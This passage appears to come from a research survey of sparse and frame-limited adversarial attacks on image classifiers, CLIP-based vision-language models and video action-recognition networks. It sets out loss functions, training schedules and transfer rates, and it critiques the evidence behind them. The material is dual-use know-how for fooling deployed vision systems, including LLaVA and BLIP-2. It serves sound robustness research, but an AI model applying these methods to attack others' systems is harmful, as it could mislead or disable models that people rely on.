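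It finds the regions with a calculation based on Grad-CAM. For each channel $d$ of one of the source's intermediate layers, let $F^{(d)}$ be the feature map and $\nabla^{(d)}$ the gradient there. The importance map is

$$I = \mathrm{upsample}\Big(\sum_d \Big(\sum_{i,j} \nabla^{(d)}_{ij}\Big) F^{(d)}\Big)$$

The attack divides this map into squares, ranks them by the Euclidean norm of the values inside, and lets the generator perturb only the top 60%. The squares measure 13 by 13 pixels for Inception-v3 and 8 by 8 for ResNet-50, which makes 529 and 784 squares per image. This restriction is loose, since the generator perturbs only 0.5% or 10% of the pixels and can choose them freely within that 60%.

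During training, the rounding step applies the mask of open squares, so the rounded score in a closed square is always 0. Ming and colleagues tried two versions of the loss that pulls scores towards their rounded values. The "hard" version compares scores with their rounded values only inside the open squares. The "soft" version also pulls every score in a closed square towards 0, and perturbations trained with it usually transferred better.

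When training began with a strong sparsity penalty, the mask soon became completely empty, so Ming and colleagues train the generator in two stages. The first stage uses no sparsity penalty and only mild guidance from the regions. The second adds the penalty and makes the guidance much stronger.

They tested EGS-TSSA on the same 5,000 images as TSAA. Each cell of the table gives TSAA's result first and then that of the soft version of EGS-TSSA, in percent:

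| Source | Cap | Density | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | none | 0.46 / 0.45 | 61.24 / 72.02 | 63.76 / 67.86 | 85.94 / 86.68 | 46.22 / 47.06 |
| Inception-v3 | 10 | 14.47 / 14.14 | 87.72 / 91.66 | 45.32 / 47.42 | 50.38 / 57.16 | 28.98 / 39.26 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.59 / 0.59 | 25.90 / 41.62 | 79.04 / 84.08 | 85.96 / 82.76 | 60.18 / 61.78 |
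| ResNet-50 | 10 | 10.52 / 10.52 | 9.20 / 14.78 | 72.90 / 91.26 | 39.48 / 57.66 | 51.18 / 44.86 |

EGS-TSSA improved on TSAA in ten of the twelve transfer tests, but the gains varied widely. Without a cap, transfer from Inception-v3 improved by at most 4 points. The largest gains were in transfer from ResNet-50, including 16 points on Inception-v3, where TSAA had trailed the older attacks. The image sizes were the same as in TSAA's test, so the mismatch in size did not rule out better transfer.

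With ResNet-50 as the source and a cap of 10, EGS-TSSA gained 18 points on VGG-16 and lost 6 on DenseNet-161. Ming and colleagues explain that the new pattern suits VGG-16 better than DenseNet-161, but this mostly restates the result. If the attack had found regions that all networks rely on, it should have helped on both.

Other evidence also suggests that perturbed pixels don't have to lie in important regions to transfer. When Ming and colleagues sorted the pixels by the importance of their region, they found that the restriction almost reversed the distribution for ResNet-50. TSAA's original generator had favoured the less important regions, yet its attacks transferred to VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 far better than any of the older attacks. Changes in important regions contributed more to EGS-TSSA's success, but EGS-TSSA also changes more pixels there, so this doesn't show that each pixel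 is more effective.

The targeted results improved most. For "bubble", with Inception-v3 as the source and 0.54% of the pixels changed, EGS-TSSA succeeded on 34.68% of images on ResNet-50, 53.72% on VGG-16 and 24.54% on DenseNet-161, compared with 4% to 10% for TSAA. EGS-TSSA's rates are also far above any that PGD₀ reached by accident. But "bubble" is the easier of He and colleagues' two targets, and success with it may not carry over to a class like "vulture".

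Vision transformers were harder to fool. The uncapped attack from Inception-v3 succeeded on 32.18% of images against ViT-S/32 and on 11.54% to 16.82% against three other transformers, where it beat TSAA by less than one percentage point. Ming and colleagues suspect that cutting the image into patches breaks up the structure of the perturbation.

The generators also disrupted three segmentation networks. The average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 64.63% on unaltered images to 36.51% with the Inception-v3 generator and 43.50% with the ResNet-50 one. With TSAA, it fell to 37.90% and 53.03%, respectively. Perturbations that harm both classification and segmentation may exploit features that many vision models share, or they may just be strong noise. Here too, a control with random pixels would help distinguish the two explanations.

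EGS-TSSA uses the source model to compute an importance map for every image it attacks. This roughly doubles the time per image, from about 6 milliseconds to between 10 and 12, which is still negligible compared with GreedyFool's.

### GPG: guiding the colours with gradients

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed GPG in *Gradient Perturbation Guidance for Boosting Sparse Adversarial Attack Transferability*. The attack guides the magnitudes of the changes instead of their positions. According to Song and Jung, it encourages the generator's proposed changes $p$ to resemble class-specific perturbations made with PGD.

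This could fix a weakness in TSAA's loss. A pixel with a score close to 0 has almost no effect on the attacked image, so the generator learns little about which colour would suit it. The margin term also stops guiding the generator once the source model misclassifies the image. If GPG compares the whole of $p$ with the PGD perturbation, every pixel gets a target colour whether or not the mask selects it. Sparse-PGD's unprojected gradient similarly keeps improving pixels that are switched off. The approach also resembles that of Lin and colleagues, who start from a dense perturbation and discard most of it. One risk is that PGD perturbations also come from the source model, so the generator may learn that model's quirks.

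GPG trains in four phases. In the first, a warm-up, the generator learns to fool the source model with no sparsity penalty. The second adds a penalty to reduce the density, the third lets the density settle, and the fourth uses a larger penalty to bring it close to the target density. Jiang and colleagues compare sparse attacks at a density of 10%, so GPG's results can be compared with those of the capped versions of TSAA and EGS-TSSA, but not with those of versions that change half a percent of the image.

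An experiment on GPG comes closer to a random-pixel control than anything in the TSAA tests. Song and Jung trained GPG on ResNet-50 with a cap of 10 and tracked its mask across epochs. The generator dropped 31% to 44% of its chosen pixels from one epoch to the next. When they restored the dropped pixels, using the generator's current colours, the average success rate on ten victim models rose by 6.1 to 9.2 percentage points. Adding the same number of random pixels raised it by only 0.9 to 2.2 points.

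The choice of pixels therefore matters for transfer, at least when the changes are small. Part of the gap may come from the colours, because the generator had rejected the random pixels twice in a row and may never have learned to colour them well. The test also adds random pixels to an attack that already works and changes them by at most 10 steps, so it doesn't measure how often a few hundred random pixels set to extreme values would fool VGG-16.

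## Measured transfer across convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models

Transfer rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers used different victim models, densities and test images. Song and Jung ran seven sparse attacks under the same conditions. Every attack used a ResNet-50 as its source and could change each colour value by at most 10 out of 255. The target was to change about 10% of the pixels, or roughly 5,000 in a 224 by 224 image. The victims were ten other ImageNet networks, five convolutional and five transformers. An attack counted as a success only if the victim had classified the unaltered image correctly.

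| Attack | Density | ResNet-50 (source) | Mean of five convolutional victims | Mean of five transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 10.00% | 100.00% | 18.78% | 6.85% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 14.46% | 5.65% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 20.27% | 6.93% |
| SparseFool | 12.90% | 100.00% | 13.67% | 4.58% |
| GreedyFool | 12.72% | 100.00% | 15.60% | 5.91% |
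| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.41% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.81% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 80.67% | 32.99% | 9.08% |
| TSAA with DFC | 9.99% | 84.63% | 40.83% | 12.65% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 10.89% | 87.54% | 29.54% | 8.47% |
| GPG with DFC | 10.82% | 83.12% | 42.09% | 13.45% |

Density feedback control (DFC) is Song and Jung's method for training a generator. Even without it, the three generators transferred better to convolutional networks than any attack that runs a new search for each image, although they fooled the source model less often. On transformers, they were only slightly ahead. Some of the transformers' errors may also come from images that any noise of this size would cause them to misclassify. The benchmark has no random-noise control, so the number of such errors is unknown.

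### Steering the density during training

In all three generators, the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each changed pixel. The value needed for a given density shifts as the generator trains, so researchers had to adjust it by hand.

DFC automates the adjustment. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), it compares the mean density $\rho_t$ of the finished masks with the target $\rho^*$:

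$$e_t = \frac{\rho_t - \rho^*}{\rho^*}$$

It then updates the price through a running adjustment $u$, which starts at zero:

$$u_{t+1} = (1-c)\,u_t + \kappa\, e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_t + u_{t+1})$$

The gain $\kappa$ is the starting penalty weight rounded down to a power of ten, and the damping $c$ sets how much of the last adjustment carries over. The generator's architecture and loss stay the same.

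Suppose the target is 10%, $c$ is 0.5, and the penalty and the gain both start at 1 (in units of $10^{-4}$). A density of 30% gives an error of 2, so the penalty rises to 3. If the density then drops to 8%, the error is −0.2, but half of the previous adjustment carries over, so the penalty rises again, to 3.8. The penalty starts to fall, to 3.7, only when the density reaches 5%. With $c = 1$ nothing carries over, and the penalty would have dropped to 2.8 as soon as the density reached 8%.

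GPG's training followed this pattern. With $c = 0.5$, the density fell to about 4%, climbed back to the target and ended at 10.8%. With $c = 1$, it stayed within one percentage point of the target from the eighth of 15 epochs onward. With $c = 0.25$, it overshot and ended at 12.6%. Mean success on the ten victims was almost the same with $c = 0.5$ (27.76%) and $c = 1$ (27.72%).

DFC still needs some tuning. The starting price that worked for GPG emptied TSAA's masks completely, so Song and Jung halved it.

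### Why a fixed price wastes useful pixels

With fixed sparsity penalties, GPG changed 15% to 18% of the pixels for most of its training. The last stage roughly doubled the penalty to bring this close to 10%, and mean transfer to the ten victim models fell from 24.6% to 19.9% within one epoch. DFC approached the 10% target from below. At epoch 11, its generator changed 9.91% of the pixels and fooled the victims on 27.08% of images, while the fixed-penalty generator changed 15.26% and fooled them on 23.22%.

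The fixed-penalty generator also dropped useful pixels, since restoring the ones it had just dropped raised transfer by 6 to 9 points. DFC replaced an even larger share of its pixels per epoch, up to 66%, but restoring them raised transfer by at most 3.5 points. Adding random pixels to its masks slightly lowered transfer.

Part of that difference arises because the fixed-price generator usually had more pixels to restore. In epochs where both dropped the same amount, 4.32% of the image, restoring those pixels added 6.1 points for the fixed-price generator and 3.4 points for DFC with $c = 1$. The waste is real, but smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

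Song and Jung attribute the improvement to the falling sparsity penalty, which lets a generator add pixels back after heavy pruning. Transfer rose as the penalty fell, which is consistent with their explanation. But the curves come from one random seed of one attack, and DFC also had a shorter warm-up than the fixed-penalty run. A hand-written schedule that raised the penalty and then lowered it might work just as well, in which case the feedback would mainly be a convenient way to find the schedule.

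### Two victims account for most of the gain

The averages hide large differences between victims. The table gives success rates in percent, and its first column takes the best per-image attack on each victim:

| Victim | Best per-image attack | GPG | GPG with DFC | TSAA | TSAA with DFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 54.7 | 73.8 | 32.3 | 75.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 62.9 | 28.7 | 59.1 |
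| VGG-16 | 22.0 | 42.5 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| TNT-S (transformer) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 23.6 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 6.7 | 8.8 | 16.8 | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Twins-S (transformer) | 8.1 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 7.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

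Almost all of DFC's gain on convolutional networks comes from DenseNet-161 and Wide ResNet-50, a wider version of the source model. On the other three convolutional networks, DFC lowered GPG's average by 0.2 points and raised TSAA's by 1.5. On Swin-T, the DFC generators did no better than Sparse-PGD. The transformers on which DFC helped most, TNT-S, ViT-S and DeiT-S, keep a grid of 16 by 16 pixel patches throughout, while Swin-T and Twins-S start with much smaller patches and merge them in stages. This might explain why DFC helped some transformers more than others, but five transformers are too few to tell.

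GPG and TSAA also had nearly the same pattern of results across the ten victim models when used with DFC. GPG's gradient guidance therefore seems to add little once the penalty varies during training.

The improvement looks smaller against older published results. He and colleagues originally reported that TSAA fooled DenseNet-161 on 51.18% of images, while Song and Jung's retrained TSAA fooled it on 28.71%, with the same source model and cap and a similar density. EGS-TSSA also did worse in the rerun. It averaged 31.5% on the three victim models common to both tests (Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161), compared with the 39.1% Ming and colleagues reported in 2024. GPG with DFC averages 38.1% on the same three models, slightly below the 2024 figure.

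The test images differ, but the ones He and colleagues used, and Ming and colleagues reused, were unusually easy to classify, so they should if anything have been harder to attack. The shared 15-epoch training schedule probably suited the older generators poorly. DFC performs best in Song and Jung's benchmark, but there is only weak evidence that it beats a well-trained EGS-TSSA.

Song and Jung acknowledge that they tested only one source model, one dataset and one target density. A different source could change the ranking of victim models, given how much better the attack transferred to relatives of ResNet-50.

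### A limit on every image changes the ranking

Since a mean density sets no limit on any single image, Song and Jung also scored the attacks a second way, counting a success only if that image's own density was within the budget. The next table gives the average over all ten victims, in percent:

| Attack | Mean density only | At most 10% of each image | At most 12% of each image |
|---|---|---|---|
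| PGD₀ | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 13.6 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| TSAA | 16.4 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| EGS-TSSA | 19.1 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| GPG | 21.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| TSAA with DFC | 26.7 | 15.7 | 22.2 |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 19.0 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| GPG with DFC | 27.8 | 13.7 | 19.6 |

Under the 10% limit, all three fixed-penalty generators fall behind PGD₀ and the unprojected Sparse-PGD, mainly because over 60% of the images that TSAA and GPG produce exceed the limit. TSAA with DFC replaces GPG with DFC as the highest scorer, and GPG with DFC now scores the same as Sparse-PGD. Raising the limit to 12% increases GPG's score by more than half and hardly affects PGD₀.

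The strict rule is closer to a real limit on an attacker, but it penalizes generators heavily because an image at 10.1% counts as a complete failure. An attacker could instead delete the lowest-scoring pixels from each oversized mask. This would probably give a result between those of the two scoring rules, and would test how well the generator ranks pixels.

DFC could improve the strict score just by bringing more images under the limit. To check this, Song and Jung split the improvement into two parts. Let $b$ be 1 if an image is within budget and $s$ be 1 if it fools the victim, with $D$ for DFC and $B$ for the baseline. The average change per image is

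$$\underbrace{\overline{(b^D - b^B)\,\tfrac{s^D + s^B}{2}}}_{\text{budget}} \;+\; \underbrace{\overline{(s^D - s^B)\,\tfrac{b^D + b^B}{2}}}_{\text{success}}$$

where the bars denote averages over images. For TSAA the budget part was 3.8 points and the success part 5.5. For GPG they were 2.6 and 3.2. On images that met the limit with and without DFC, success rose from 18.8% to 32.0% for TSAA and from 26.6% to 35.5% for GPG. So DFC does make the perturbations themselves more effective, at least on average across these victims.

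### Why DFC does not help EGS-TSSA

EGS-TSSA can change pixels only in the 60% of the image that matters most to the source model. DFC can vary how many pixels the generator changes within that area, but it can't let the generator change pixels outside it. With a fixed penalty on changed pixels, the restriction raised TSAA's strict score by 3.1 points, 2.1 of which came from keeping more images within the pixel budget. DFC keeps images within budget without the restriction, so when the two are combined, the restriction only has the disadvantage of putting the other 40% of the image off limits.

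Song and Jung tested this by removing the restriction from the trained generators' output. They combined the masks from consecutive epochs and averaged the results over eight epochs. Without the restriction, the DFC generator fooled the victim models on 25.4% of images and the fixed-penalty one on 22.4%. With it, the figures were 16.7% and 17.2%, so DFC's advantage came entirely from changes outside the permitted area.

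*Supplementary Materials for “Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack”* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that changes can transfer without lying in the regions that matter for classification. An unrestricted generator for ResNet-50 places its changes near the image border, and all four networks tested labelled its altered images "jigsaw puzzle" more often than anything else. Under the restriction, the errors spread over many labels. An unrestricted generator may therefore learn a texture that several networks mistake for the same object, whatever the photograph shows, and this texture could transfer well without covering important regions.

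### Transformers as victims and as sources

Dense attacks lose less of their effectiveness than sparse ones when they transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) reports success rates for several dense attacks with ResNet-50 as the source model. A fairly simple attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps fooled three convolutional networks on 66% to 92% of images, a ViT on 49.5% and a Swin transformer on 45.1%. The strongest attack reached 75.5% on the ViT and 71.3% on the Swin transformer. In Song and Jung's benchmark, the best average success rate for a sparse attack on transformers is about a third of the best on convolutional networks.

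The gap remains when the cap is removed. EGS-TSSA's uncapped generator for ResNet-50 changed 0.59% of the pixels and fooled three transformers on 9% to 10% of images, but it fooled a fourth, ViT-S/32, on 28.7%. That fits Ming and colleagues' suggestion that patches break up the perturbation, because ViT-S/32's patches are 32 pixels wide and divide the image in fewer places. However, this is only one model, and it may be weaker in other ways.

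*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) offers another possible reason. It found that transformers rely less than convolutional networks on high-frequency patterns, meaning sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. An isolated altered pixel is about as high-frequency as a pattern can be, so scattered changes may work better against convolutional networks than against transformers. Comparing scattered pixels with compact blobs of the same area and amplitude would test this.

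The same paper found that dense perturbations made on transformers transferred better to other models, perhaps because they depend less on patterns specific to the source model. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reported a similar difference on ImageNet. Perturbations made on a large convolutional network fooled a ViT on 11.8% of images, while those made on the ViT fooled the convolutional network on 34.3%. Song and Jung used no transformer as a source, so their benchmark cannot show whether sparse attacks also transfer better from transformers.

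*STROKE* used transformers as source models, with coloured strokes covering about 2% of the image. The strokes transferred moderately well between related convolutional networks and less well between convolutional networks and transformers. The search stops as soon as the source model makes an error, which probably left many of the images only just across that model's decision boundary. Continuing the search past that point might raise the transfer rates.

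### Two diagonal lines against vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and can describe the image or answer questions about it. Many of these models reuse an image encoder from CLIP or a similar system. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so it can classify images without further training by comparing an image's vector with the vector of a short text for each class. Corrupting the image vector could therefore disrupt several tasks at once.

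Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, try to do this by changing only two crossing diagonal lines. The support is fixed in advance, so the attack only has to choose the colours. It lowers the source model's margin for the correct class, moves the image vector $v$ towards the vectors of wrong captions and answers $p_j$, and moves it away from correct ones $q_j$:

$$-\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_j \langle v, p_j\rangle + \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_j \langle v, q_j\rangle$$

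Here $N_p$ and $N_q$ are the numbers of wrong and correct texts. XSPA also penalises large changes and abrupt jumps along each line. To improve transfer, it adds momentum and randomly resizes the image during the search.

At 224 by 224, the lines cover 1.76% of the image, or about 880 pixels. Hu and colleagues tested the attack on 300 everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Accuracy fell from 97% to 30% on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, from 93% to 40.7% on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and from 98% to about 60% on both Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 and EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. They also tested six vision-language models, using GPT-4 to score captions and answers out of 100:

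| Victim | Image encoder | Captions, before and after | Answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 78.6 / 46.4 | 68.0 / 47.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.1 / 44.2 | 64.0 / 48.9 |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.2 / 11.6 | 45.0 / 14.3 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L version | a ViT-L | 75.1 / 21.9 | 63.0 / 18.6 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 75.0 / 59.0 | 54.0 / 19.7 |
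| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 76.5 / 40.9 | 68.0 / 43.7 |

These drops are large for so few pixels, but the captioning scores are unreliable. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini grade the same outputs, the graders agreed on 93% of answers, but their caption scores correlated at only 0.58. The "before" scores for answers are all whole numbers, unlike the "after" scores, which suggests that the two sets of scores may come from different sets of questions.

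It is unclear how much of this is transfer. Hu and colleagues do not name the source model for their main results. If it was CLIP ViT-L/14, then both LLaVA models and OpenFlamingo contain the source's image encoder, and the attack had white-box access to the part of each victim that it corrupted. Their ablation tests used OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 as the source, which is also the encoder that lost the most accuracy. If they used it for the main results too, no victim in the table shares the source's weights. The ablations also plot the search's progress on all four encoders, so Hu and colleagues may have attacked each one directly in the classification test, with no transfer.

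A shared encoder could explain why an attack transfers to a victim, but not how much damage it does. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 use the same encoder, yet the attack lowered OpenFlamingo's caption score by 59 points and LLaVA-1.5's by only 32. BLIP-2 lost fewer points than InstructBLIP on captions but more on question answering, although both pair the same encoder with the same type of language model. The parts after the encoder must matter too. Even with OpenCLIP as the source, the encoders are all transformers trained to match images with text, so these results are little evidence of how the attack would affect victims with a different kind of encoder.

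An appendix reports a better-controlled test, which names OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 as the source model. On 384 by 384 images, the lines covered 1,532 pixels (1.04%), and each pixel value could change by up to 64 out of 255. XSPA produced the chosen wrong class on 83.4% of images. Changing the same number of pixels where the source was most sensitive succeeded on 94.4%, so the X shape makes the attack weaker on its source. Hu and colleagues therefore present XSPA as a stress test rather than the best choice of pixels. They also do not claim that this evidence shows the changes are imperceptible, despite the paper's title.

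They then tested whether the chosen error transferred to two vision-language models, using 214 images that suited all the tasks. XSPA made the source model choose the target class on 177 of them. BLIP-2 did not mention the target in any caption, and LLaVA-1.6 gave at least one of the planned wrong answers on only nine images. The version that changed the most sensitive pixels did no better, with no captions mentioning the target and planned wrong answers on eight images. The lines may still have made the captions and answers worse, even though they almost never produced the chosen error.

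## Attacks that alter a few frames of a video

In a video, an attacker can limit how many frames change instead of how many pixels. If a clip has $T$ frames and $E_t$ is the change to frame $t$, an attack is temporally sparse when

$$\#\{t : E_t \neq 0\} \le k, \qquad k \ll T$$

Most of these attacks don't limit how many pixels they change within a chosen frame. They alter the whole frame slightly, so they are sparse in time but dense in space. One frame of a 40-frame clip contains 2.5% of the clip's pixels, a larger share than many pixel attacks change in an image.

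An attacker has far fewer combinations to search when choosing frames than when choosing pixels. A 40-frame video offers 40 ways to choose one frame and 91,390 ways to choose four, while a small image offers about $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels. Predicting how the model will respond to an altered frame is harder. A video model combines many frames into one answer, and depending on its design, it may amplify the effect of a single frame, dilute it, or never process that frame.

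### A penalty on whole frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, described an early white-box attack on action recognition, the task of naming what someone in a clip is doing. It minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2 \;-\; \ell\big(y,\, f(X+E)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the correct label $y$. The sum is the L2,1 norm: the Euclidean size of each frame's change, added up over the frames.

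Suppose an attacker can either make a change of size 1 in each of four frames or a change of size 2 in one frame. The overall Euclidean size is 2 in both cases, but the L2,1 norm is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so the penalty favours the single frame. It can also push a frame's change all the way to zero, because its pull doesn't weaken as the change shrinks. At the optimum, a frame can stay untouched only if

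$$\|\nabla_{x_t} \ell\|_2 \le \lambda$$

so $\lambda$ works as a price per frame, much like TSAA's price per pixel.

The penalty encourages sparsity but doesn't set the number of frames changed, so Wei and colleagues added a mask that allows changes only in the first few frames. They got their best-known results with this mask on 40-frame clips from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 actions. They did not cap the amplitude of the changes.

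| Frames altered | Share of the clip | Success rate | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 20% | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 10% | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 59.7% | 1.93 |

(Wei and colleagues call the share of *clean* frames "sparsity", so their 97.5% means one altered frame.)

The first frame is so effective because of the network they attacked. An image network describes each frame, and a recurrent network then goes through the descriptions $c(x_t)$ in order, updating a hidden state:

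$$h_t = R\big(h_{t-1},\, c(x_t)\big)$$

A change to frame 1 alters the state $h_1$, which feeds into every later state. In the published examples, the network kept mislabeling later frames that were unaltered. The effect can fade, however. In one of four examples with the first eight frames altered, the network labeled the last four frames correctly again. Changes also shrank over the clip under an ordinary Euclidean penalty, so the L2,1 norm alone doesn't explain the advantage of early frames.

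An attacker can exploit this by computing the change on a shortened clip and pasting the altered frames into the full video. One step of the computation took 2.85 seconds for 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for a single frame.

Wei and colleagues altered 20 of the 40 frames in their transfer test, so it is less relevant to sparse attacks. The changes transferred between three types of recurrent network at rates of 82% to 97%, and from those to a network that averages the frames at rates of 67% to 77%. The networks seem to share the same image network and differ only in the last stage, which combines the frames. This would make transfer much easier than between unrelated models.

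### Ranking frames with queries

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, a team whose lead author is a different Wei, select frames without gradients. Their attacker sees only the winning label and its probability. On a 16-frame clip, the untargeted attack works roughly as follows:

1. Take a clip from another class and compute its difference from the clip under attack. Adding the whole difference turns one clip into the other, so the model errs.
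2. Restore each frame in turn and query the model. If the wrong label keeps a high probability, that frame's change wasn't doing much.
3. Starting with the least useful frames, restore them one after another, as long as the model still errs and the size of the change stays under a bound.
4. Refine what is left by testing small random adjustments and estimating which direction brings the decision boundary closer.

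The label-only Pointwise attack on images works in much the same way.

Frame selection alone saved few queries. On UCF101, the median number of queries fell from 17,998 to 16,292 for C3D, a network that applies convolutions across time as well as space, but rose from 12,360 to 14,714 for a recurrent network. Restricting the change to salient regions within the chosen frames helped more, and the two restrictions together saved 27% to 32% of queries across two networks and two datasets. In targeted attacks, frame selection alone increased the number of queries, because finding the frames took about 40% of them.

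The attack was also not very sparse. In the main untargeted runs with frame selection alone, it altered about 12 or 13 of the 16 frames. In a test on 30 clips, Wei and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change. The attack then needed to alter only 2.6 frames on average, but the mean change within those frames was about twice as large.

*TenAd* (2025) criticises the ranking for scoring frames individually rather than as sets. Two neighbouring frames might each seem dispensable because either can substitute for the other. Restoring frames one after another catches that mistake, but it can't find good combinations that the ranking left out. Later attacks, listed in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025), use reinforcement learning to train an agent to select frames, or frames and regions together.

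### Why one frame can be enough

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) give the clearest account of why single frames matter. They perturbed each frame of a 32-frame clip separately, using 30 gradient steps and a cap on the perturbation's amplitude. They tested three convolutional networks on 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400, a standard video dataset covering 400 actions.

Two of the networks had weak frames at regular intervals. In I3D they were frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, and in SlowFast they were frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. The causes lie in how each network takes in the clip:

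- **I3D** starts with a filter that covers five frames and moves two frames at a time. A pooling layer then keeps every second result, so the 32 frames shrink to eight sets of features. The average weights on the filter's five frames are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame carries nearly 60% of the total. With the usual padding, the surviving windows are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on, which puts their fifth frames at 3, 7, 11 and so on: exactly the weak ones.
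- **SlowFast** has two branches. The fast branch uses all 32 frames and the slow one uses every fourth. The weak frames are the eight that enter both.
- **ir-CSN** skips no frames in its first layers, and it has no such pattern. It is fairly weak everywhere. With a cap of 16, the attack succeeded on at least 75.4% of clips at every position. Success was highest near the two ends of the clip, perhaps because the zeros that pad the clip there make the change stand out.

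Attacking only the weakest position (frame 31, 29 or 1) gave these success rates with full access to the model:

| Network | Cap 2 of 255 | Cap 4 | Cap 8 | Cap 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

The attacker can find the weak positions without gradients. Adding random noise of up to 64 steps to single frames of 100 clips revealed them.

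One altered frame is on screen for 33 or 40 milliseconds, so one would expect viewers to miss the change. In a small test with four source videos, fifteen people compared original and attacked videos and reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos. They easily spotted the stronger changes when they saw the frame as a still image.

Hwang and colleagues also built universal changes, which need a looser cap. With a cap of 32 steps, a single-frame change fitted to 1,500 videos fooled each network on more than 80% of new clips. In a live stream, the attacker doesn't know where the model's clip begins, so the researchers altered four frames in every 32, placed so that one always falls on a weak position. This attack succeeded on more than 70% of clips when fitted to 1,000 videos.

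The experiments tested transfer between frame positions but not between networks. The attack may transfer poorly from I3D to SlowFast, because frame 31, the best frame to attack for I3D, is one that SlowFast's slow branch never uses.

### DeepSAVA: searching for the frame

*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepSAVA, an attack that searches each clip for the best frame to alter instead of working out the weak frames from the model's architecture. DeepSAVA picks a frame, optimises a change to it by gradient descent and records the final loss. A Bayesian optimiser then uses the losses recorded so far to pick the frame with the largest expected improvement, and the cycle repeats. The change combines added noise with a slight warp that shifts pixels sideways, up or down. A penalty keeps the result similar to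 the original as measured by SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

These are the success rates on UCF101 when an attack alters one of 40 frames (2.5%). The attacks could change that frame by any amount, but each could take at most 100 steps.

| Network | L2,1 attack, first frame | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network with a recurrent layer | 52.8% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
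| Inception-v3, an image network | 42.3% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| I3D | 10.1% | 47.6% | 99.9% |

DeepSAVA also fooled I3D on 99.9% of clips from HMDB51, a second set of action videos. Its success depends on how much it is allowed to change the video. When Mu and colleagues required an SSIM of at least 0.98, where 1 means identical, DeepSAVA fooled I3D on 35.4% of clips. With a minimum of 0.96, the rate was 96.2%.

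Choosing the frame instead of always using frame 1 more than doubled the success rate on I3D but hardly mattered for the recurrent network. Both results fit the earlier explanations. Frame 1 is not among the frames where Hwang and colleagues found I3D to be weak. It was already a good choice for the recurrent network, which carries an early change forward. The Bayesian search mostly saves time, since trying all 40 candidates gave the same success rates but took 70 seconds per clip instead of 16.

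The transfer test altered seven frames (17.5%) of each clip. Mu and colleagues describe the rows of their results table as the networks on which the changes were made, but their discussion makes sense only if the rows are the networks being attacked. On that reading, changes made on the other networks fooled I3D on just 9% to 14% of clips. I3D was therefore the hardest network to fool by transfer, even though an attacker with full access could fool it almost every time by altering one frame. Changes made on either of two recurrent networks fooled the other on about 85% of clips, but both relied on features from the same image network.

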